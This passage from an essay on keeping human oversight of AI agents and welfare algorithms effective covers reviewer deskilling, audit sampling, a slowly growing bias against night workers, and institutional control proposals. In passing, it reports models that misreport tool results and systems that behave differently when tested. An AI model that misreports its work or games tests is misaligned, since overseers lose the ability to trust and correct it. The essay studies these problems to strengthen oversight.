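But the study was observational, and the two periods may have differed in other ways. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including 734 with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a smaller share than they had found without AI in the first. The doctors' attention may have declined too much for AI to make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. A comparison with centres that never introduced AI would have helped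 to separate these explanations.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may have kept the skill but looked less carefully because they had got used to a machine pointing things out. The effect on a patient examined without AI is the same either way, but the remedy would be different. Practice helps people recover a lost skill, whereas a lapse in attention may need feedback or a change in routine.

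The doctors in this study were also doing the examinations themselves rather than approving an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues extend the finding to people who do much less of the task, which is reasonable but untested. They also cite initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model have less connectivity between brain regions. This evidence is even less relevant to oversight because it does not show whether the writers became worse at finding errors.

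In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Nicolas Spatola (2026) reports that people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so readers can't tell how large the effect was. A Nevada draft is also a direct answer.

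People who start work after the AI arrives may never learn the skill. Nevada's department recommends its tool for training new referees, and Stanfield said it can find law that a referee has never seen, which the referee then "simply" verifies. But to verify that an unfamiliar law is the right one, a referee has to know which other laws might apply. Referees are more likely to learn this by writing rulings than by signing even a much larger number of them.

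### Pauses, rotation and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents stop for approval only before consequential actions. Daniel's agent could read records and compare figures freely but would have to ask before contacting an employer or freezing a payment. If that reduced the requests from 12 to one per file, he could spend his six minutes on the decision that affects Marta most. The agent could also show related actions together, so that he sees which tax record led to which conclusion.

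They would also have the reviewer think at each pause, for example by recording a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. The evidence for this comes mostly from simpler tasks, such as Buçinca and colleagues' meal-planning experiment. Participants in that experiment did not have to follow 60 actions, and a reviewer who must answer the same question 80 times a day may start answering automatically.

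Rotation and compulsory breaks are based on older research into fatigue, including the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited. People who watch agents probably tire too. The best length for a shift is less clear, because reviewing files involves more thought than watching a dial. Rotating reviewers every hour also adds work on a long-running task, because each new person has to find out what the agent has already done.

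Regular practice without AI has wide support. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, compares it to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot, and argues that employers should require it instead of leaving it to individuals. But the Polish study gives some reason for doubt. After the centres introduced AI, doctors still performed 47% of examinations without it, far more practice than most offices would allow, and unaided detection still fell. If the fall was real and AI caused it, unaided work alone did not protect them. Bainbridge's argument about feedback suggests that offices might do better to tell people afterwards what they missed.

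Employers can also watch for signs that review is getting weaker, such as a referee's checking time falling from 25 minutes to 8 while the cases stay equally difficult. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it to judge performance. A referee who knows she is being timed can also leave a file open without reading it. Planted errors are harder to get around, and they directly measure whether she catches mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed planted error with a break or more training.

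### The case for less human review

An agency could rely less on reviewers' abilities, rather than try to protect them, by automating some checks. An ordinary program can confirm in seconds, without the lapses that fatigue causes in reviewers, that a cited law exists, that each quotation appears in the transcript and that the AI tool opened every document. Such checks would have caught the invented quotations in the federal court orders, and probably the documents that Nevada's tool overlooked in testing. They would not catch a real law applied to the wrong situation.

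Mitchell and colleagues also propose automated checks, so the disagreement is about how much work remains for people. They expect a good deal to remain, because a check can only test for something that someone has specified in advance, and agents are useful because they can act in situations nobody has specified. A second AI model could look for less predictable errors, but it may miss the same ones as the first.

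Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that better models will make oversight easier. They cite Yin and colleagues, who found that strengthening models' reasoning made them more likely to invent tools or misreport what tools had returned. This suggests that improving a model can increase some kinds of error, but it doesn't show that newer models make more errors overall. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that people will simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions.

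The argument for less review gets stronger as accuracy improves, because fewer drafts need correcting and referees can introduce errors into the rest. If Nevada's tool got 99% of rulings right, the state might do better to check facts and citations automatically, have referees decide a random sample of appeals without seeing a draft, and compare their rulings with the tool's.

The state would then know whether it could trust the tool in general, but in most appeals nobody would compare the ruling with the evidence. Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment systems in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that governments should use such tools only after establishing that the tools are "as good as or better than a human". Nevada would need to know how often its referees are wrong when they write rulings themselves. The 90% threshold in its contract and the 75% time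 saving in its award entry don't measure that.

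## Proposals for sharing oversight among institutions and the public

A Nevada referee who notices a mistake in one draft ruling can't tell from it how often the tool makes mistakes or whether it is getting worse. Someone has to collect results from many cases to find that out, and someone needs the power to act on the findings. Researchers disagree about when this checking should happen, who should do it and how much say the people affected should have.

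A bias that grows slowly is a good test of their proposals, because no single decision reveals it.

### A bias that grows by a point a month

Suppose Marta's city uses a program to assess who is eligible for welfare. It handles 8,000 applications a month and proposes refusing 1,600 of them. Of these proposed refusals, 400 are wrong, or 5% of all applications. Daniel and four colleagues confirm or override every proposal.

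One applicant in ten works nights, often as a cleaner. The program was trained on files with monthly payslips and tends to count weekly payments as undeclared extra income. It therefore wrongly proposes refusing 25% of night workers on weekly pay, compared with 5% of everyone else. At launch no night worker is on weekly pay, but each month another 5% of night workers switch to it.

| | At launch | After 6 months | After 12 months |
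|---|---|---|---|
| Night workers on weekly pay | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| Wrong refusals proposed, night workers | 5% | 11% | 17% |
| Wrong refusals proposed, all applicants | 5.0% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Wrong refusals of night workers among Daniel's 400 files a week | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Daniel would have to notice five extra mistakes a week among 400 files, after the weekly number had risen one at a time over a year. A manager who watched only the overall error rate would see it rise by just over one percentage point.

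### Justifying the program before anyone uses it

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) proposes requiring the city to defend the program before launch. It also contains the survey of 41 policies that Crick cites. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

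Green's first criticism is that all three approaches rely on people to do something that most of the evidence suggests they do badly. Police in London who were supposed to check a live facial recognition system thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions have frequently overridden advice to release defendants before trial, and have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's call workers overrode many errors, but cites other research in which wrong outputs made experts' judgements worse.

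His second criticism is that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system easier to introduce and its owners harder to blame. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief and all three companies behind the system blamed the way officers had investigated. The officers did investigate badly, but they had not chosen the system, which the chief has admitted is wrong 96% of the time.

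Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes decisions, and then it has to be good enough to justify that influence.

Green instead proposes a two-stage rule. The agency must first explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It must then publish this justification, which the public must review and approve before the agency may use the algorithm. If officials would have to override the algorithm often, Green thinks the agency should improve it or not use it.

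The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who can still decide against buying the program. Once the city has signed a contract and reassigned its staff, it has strong reasons to explain problems away.

But proving that a program reduces errors can take a lot of staff time. Suppose caseworkers get 7% of applications wrong on their own and 5% wrong with the program. To have an 80% chance of confirming that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the city would need about 4,400 files with known answers, half decided with the program and half without. If establishing the right answer takes an hour per file, the work would take one person about two and a half years.

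A city that can't afford the required testing would keep its old procedure, which nobody has tested either. Amsterdam's caseworkers also had biases, so requiring evidence only for algorithms can protect an unfair status quo. Requiring the same test for existing procedures would be fairer but would cost even more.

Public approval does not guarantee fairness. The Dutch parliament passed the laws behind the harsh recovery of childcare benefits, and a majority may readily approve a strict program that mostly affects other people.

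Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, shares the doubts about reviewers but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow an AI's advice least when it would help them most. He concludes that decision-makers who know they do this should bind themselves in advance to follow the AI's advice. That could work well for a program that stays accurate. In Marta's city, however, Daniel would confirm every wrong refusal, and the city would depend entirely on someone else to notice the bias.

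A review before launch would probably miss the bias too, because no night worker is on weekly pay yet. Reviewers would catch it only if somebody asked how the program reads weekly payslips. A cleaners' union might well ask, which is a practical reason to involve the public. The city council could also make its approval expire after a year unless the city repeats the tests.

Canada's federal government already requires something like a written justification. Before a department automates a decision, it must complete and publish the results of an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that rates the system's likely effects on a four-level scale. Green notes that for decisions with a "high" or "very high" impact, the rules require people to intervene at specific points and a person to make the final decision.

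The Canadian assessment at least makes officials think about possible harm before they start. But it does not require public approval, and the department answers the questions itself. A department that rates its system one level too low can avoid the requirement for a human decision. The rules also require a human decision-maker at the upper levels even if no one has shown that this person improves the decisions. Green criticizes the assumption that they do.

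### Building distrust into oversight

Johann Laux, an Oxford researcher and one of Gaube's co-authors, focuses on the human overseers. Some will lack the necessary skill and others will have the wrong incentives, so he wants institutions that limit the resulting damage, an approach he calls institutionalised distrust.

The idea comes from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a government partly because elections and courts protect them if it abuses that trust. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka called this the paradox of democracy and listed twelve principles behind it, which Laux condenses into six for overseeing AI.

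| Principle | What it requires | Would it expose the weekly pay bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that caseworkers and auditors can do their jobs | Only if the tests include weekly payslips |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors serve fixed terms and then rotate | A new auditor may question old assumptions |
| Collective decisions | Groups decide instead of individuals | Perhaps, if a member knows how cleaners get paid |
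| Limited competence | No oversight body has unchecked power, and equally skilled bodies check each other | Another auditor may find what the first missed |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can appeal or sue, and negligent overseers may be liable | Yes, if a refused applicant brings a case |
| Transparency | The public can see how oversight works and how well overseers perform | Yes, if the figures are broken down by occupation |

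All six principles apply to auditors, who can only correct a decision afterwards. Four also apply to Daniel, who can change a decision before it takes effect. The exceptions are rotation and the limits on an oversight body's power. Rotation gives auditors a fixed term, which removes the incentive to go easy on a client in the hope of another contract.

Groups can protect against error as well as corruption. The AI Act's rule for biometric matches requires two people to agree, but Laux points out that two are usually too few to gain much from pooling judgements. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. A majority vote of three independent reviewers would confirm about 22% of false matches and reject about 3% of correct ones. Requiring two reviewers to agree would also produce fewer wrong confirmations than a single reviewer, but more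 wrong rejections. Much of the advantage of majority voting disappears if the reviewers influence each other.

Distrust has drawbacks besides the extra salaries. Auditors who rotate every two years may leave just as they have learned how the program works. An auditor who never saw last year's figures can also easily miss a slow trend, so rotation needs good records. Laux acknowledges the conflict between rotation and skill, and suggests a minimum level of competence for every auditor.

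He also suggests that competition between oversight providers might improve their work, and compares it to the competition between Airbus and Boeing over how far pilots should be able to override automation. The analogy seems weak because airlines want aircraft that don't crash, while a company that pays for its own audit may prefer the auditor who finds the least. Competition would work better if a regulator chose the auditors.

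A more basic objection is that the principles do not settle what overseers should achieve. Everyone can agree that fewer deaths are better, but auditors with different views of fairness may rotate, vote and publish their results and still disagree about whether the program is biased. Laux recognises this difficulty and warns against written justifications that create an illusion of certainty.

Meta's Oversight Board is a version of such an appeals body. It reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, and in 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Facebook's partly automated system had removed. Its members have varied backgrounds, which fits the argument for collective decisions. But a panel that examines individual posts in depth cannot easily detect a gradual change across millions of them.

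### What a random audit can find

An auditor who can't read 8,000 files a month could check a random sample. If 5% of decisions are wrong, each file has a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that 59 random files are all correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so a sample of that size has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. If only 1% of decisions were wrong, the auditor would need 299 files for the same chance of finding an error.

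The auditor still has to recognise the error. If she spots 60% of the errors she reads, her chance of finding at least one in 59 files falls to about 83%, and she would need to read 99 files to get back to 95%. She should also decide each file before seeing the program's answer, to avoid anchoring on it.

Finding one error would not tell the city much, because it already knows the program makes mistakes. After a year, a random sample of 59 files would contain only about six night workers. The program would have wrongly proposed refusing one of them, which is not enough to infer a bias.

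The auditor would do better to draw 200 files from night workers and 200 from other applicants. After six months, she should find about 22 mistakes among the night workers and ten among the others. After a year, the numbers would be about 34 and ten, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. At an hour per file, each audit would take 400 hours. But she would divide the files this way only if she already suspected that the program treats night workers differently.

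### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues' framework assigns different work to different people, because no one person can see everything that matters. They developed it at a seminar in June and July 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write in the seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, that the participants included psychologists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists.

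In the real-time layer, someone like Daniel checks individual outputs and can change them before they do harm. In the systemic layer, analysts or developers look at many results together and can retrain the program or redesign the task. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces the law and the city's contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might order developers to retrain a model based on patients' reports.

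Everyone has the same basic tasks of monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding what to do and intervening. They can also pass a problem on. Daniel can override a wrong refusal but can't retrain the program, so he needs a way to tell an analyst that weekly payslips keep causing trouble.

This framework gives the city its best chance of noticing the bias early. An analyst can see that refusals are rising without knowing which ones are wrong. If the program initially proposes refusing 20% of night workers, the share reaches 23% after three months, or 184 people a month instead of 160. Chance alone would seldom produce that difference. The increase might have an innocent explanation, but the analyst can use it to decide to read night workers' files first.

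However, the analyst sees only what the dashboard shows. A city worried about discrimination would probably compare refusals by nationality, gender and age. It might not think to include night work, and the trend would then be hard to notice, because the overall refusal rate would rise from 20% to just 21.2% in a year.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template in which organisations describe the task, the people responsible and what they can do. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, two people were formally responsible for oversight, and filling in the template revealed a risk that each would leave problems to the other. Organisations can use the template to find such risks before an applicant is harmed.

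The trials showed that the template helps people think about oversight, but did not measure whether it reduces harmful decisions. A city could fill in every box and still leave the analyst's job vacant. The layers can also all belong to the same organisation. If the head of the benefits office manages Daniel, the analyst and the compliance officer, their three reports of the same problem may all end with that one person.

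### Bringing in the people affected

Auditors and analysts can measure mistakes, but somebody must first decide which mistakes matter most. Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that this is a political question. A human in the loop is not enough for a welfare program, which has to balance the interests of applicants and taxpayers, whereas a pilot watching an autopilot serves a goal that everyone on board shares.

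Rahwan therefore proposes putting "society in the loop", which he defines as a human in the loop plus a social contract. Society would have to agree on trade-offs between values, such as privacy and security, and on who benefits and who loses. In Marta's city, people would decide how many honest applicants the city may wrongly refuse to avoid one wrong payment. Engineers would build the program to follow that limit, and auditors would keep checking that it does.

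This approach is attractive because a choice like this is no longer hidden in a technical setting, but public preferences are hard to collect fairly. Rahwan and his coauthors gathered over 30 million decisions from an online survey about how driverless cars should act in moral dilemmas. A similar survey about welfare would mostly reach people who have never applied for it, and they could easily outvote night workers.

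The journalist Walter Lippmann thought the public could not know enough to make policy and should only act as a check on those in power. Rahwan accepts much of this objection but replies that experts can't decide a society's values by themselves. Both points seem right for welfare. Residents don't need to understand decision trees to say that a wrongful refusal is worse than a small overpayment.

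In practice, "society" can also cover only part of the public. *Beyond the Interface* (Mafi, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for a video surveillance system and analyses 269 comments from interviews and focus groups. The participants it lists are security personnel, local business owners and law enforcement professionals. They know useful things about false alarms, but the list omits the people on camera, who have different interests.

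Rahwan recommends checking compliance by examining how a program behaves, because its source code reveals little about how it will treat people. An auditor could submit 100 pairs of invented but valid applications, identical except that one shows monthly pay and the other weekly pay. Given its bias, the program can be expected to propose refusing about five of the monthly versions and 25 of the weekly ones. This test would expose the bias on the first day, before it affected anyone. However, he warns that a system may behave differently during a test, as some cars did in emissions tests, so auditors also need to monitor real decisions.

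Such a test requires someone to think of weekly pay, and the cleaners are the most likely to do so. Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University told the Dagstuhl seminar that ordinary users often find harms that formal audits miss. In her talk, which Langer and colleagues summarise, she presented WeAudit, a platform where users can investigate systems together. Search engine users can compare the results of many searches, but a welfare applicant gets one letter, so she would need a union or advice centre to collect letters from many people.

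Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, and on their relationships with its developers and the people affected. On this view, people maintain expertise by working together, and an AI system can weaken it by sounding so certain that nobody asks a colleague for advice.

Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops likewise wanted to exchange views with other overseers. In the welfare office, five caseworkers would together receive ten wrong refusals of night workers a week at the start of the year and about 34 a week by the end. If they recognised half of those 34 and discussed them at a weekly meeting, they would have about 17 examples to compare. A developer at the meeting might remember that the training files contained only monthly payslips.

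These conversations take time away from files, and good relationships are difficult to require by law. Banks offers a theory and cites research on professional work, but does not test whether closer relationships lead to fewer wrong decisions. Closer relationships are also in tension with Laux's proposal. Knowing the developers well can help a caseworker get a fault fixed quickly, but it may make an auditor hesitate to report one. The city could encourage close contact between caseworkers and developers while limiting the auditors' contact with developers.

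Appeals give affected people a formal role in oversight. If caseworkers caught half of the wrong refusals, after a year the city would still wrongly refuse about 68 night workers a month, up from 20 at the start. If 12% of them appealed, as patients did in Medicare Advantage, appeals would rise from about two a month to eight. An appeals officer who recorded why each refusal was wrong could spot the pattern within a few months.

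Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. A successful appeal also fixes only one case. Even if Marta gets her money, the next cleaner may get the same refusal unless the appeals officer reports the cause to someone who can change the program.

### Expertise, data, money and the power to stop

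All these arrangements need people who can judge the program without relying on the vendor. If the vendor alone tests it, the city learns only about the problems the vendor thought to look for. An independent team would need statisticians and people who understand welfare law and irregular work. Few small cities could employ such a team, but several could share one.

To find the weekly pay bias, the team must also know how often applicants are paid, even if the program does not use that as an input. To find discrimination by nationality, it must know their nationalities. If privacy law keeps outsiders from seeing the records, city staff can run the tests for them, as they did for Lighthouse Reports in Amsterdam. Outsiders can learn from public registers like the Dutch one that a system exists, but the registers don't provide this kind of evidence.

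Two 400-file audits a year would take 800 hours, or about half of one employee's time. An office with five caseworkers reviewing 96,000 applications a year can afford that. The test Green would require before launch costs more than five times as much, so it makes sense for cities that buy the same program to share the expense.

Finally, someone must be able to stop a program, not just advise against it as Amsterdam's Participation Council did. A city could let an independent auditor suspend a program until the elected city council has voted on it. That would prevent officials from ignoring a warning, though a cautious auditor might suspend a program that does more good than harm.

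A legal power to stop the program is of little use if the city can't manage without it. If a full assessment by hand takes half an hour, 8,000 applications a month would need 25 caseworkers, and the city has five. The city could instead suspend only the refusals. The program would still approve applications without review, and the five caseworkers would decide the other 1,600 by hand, which would take all 800 of their monthly working hours. The city would have to accept some wrong approvals until the vendor fixes the program.
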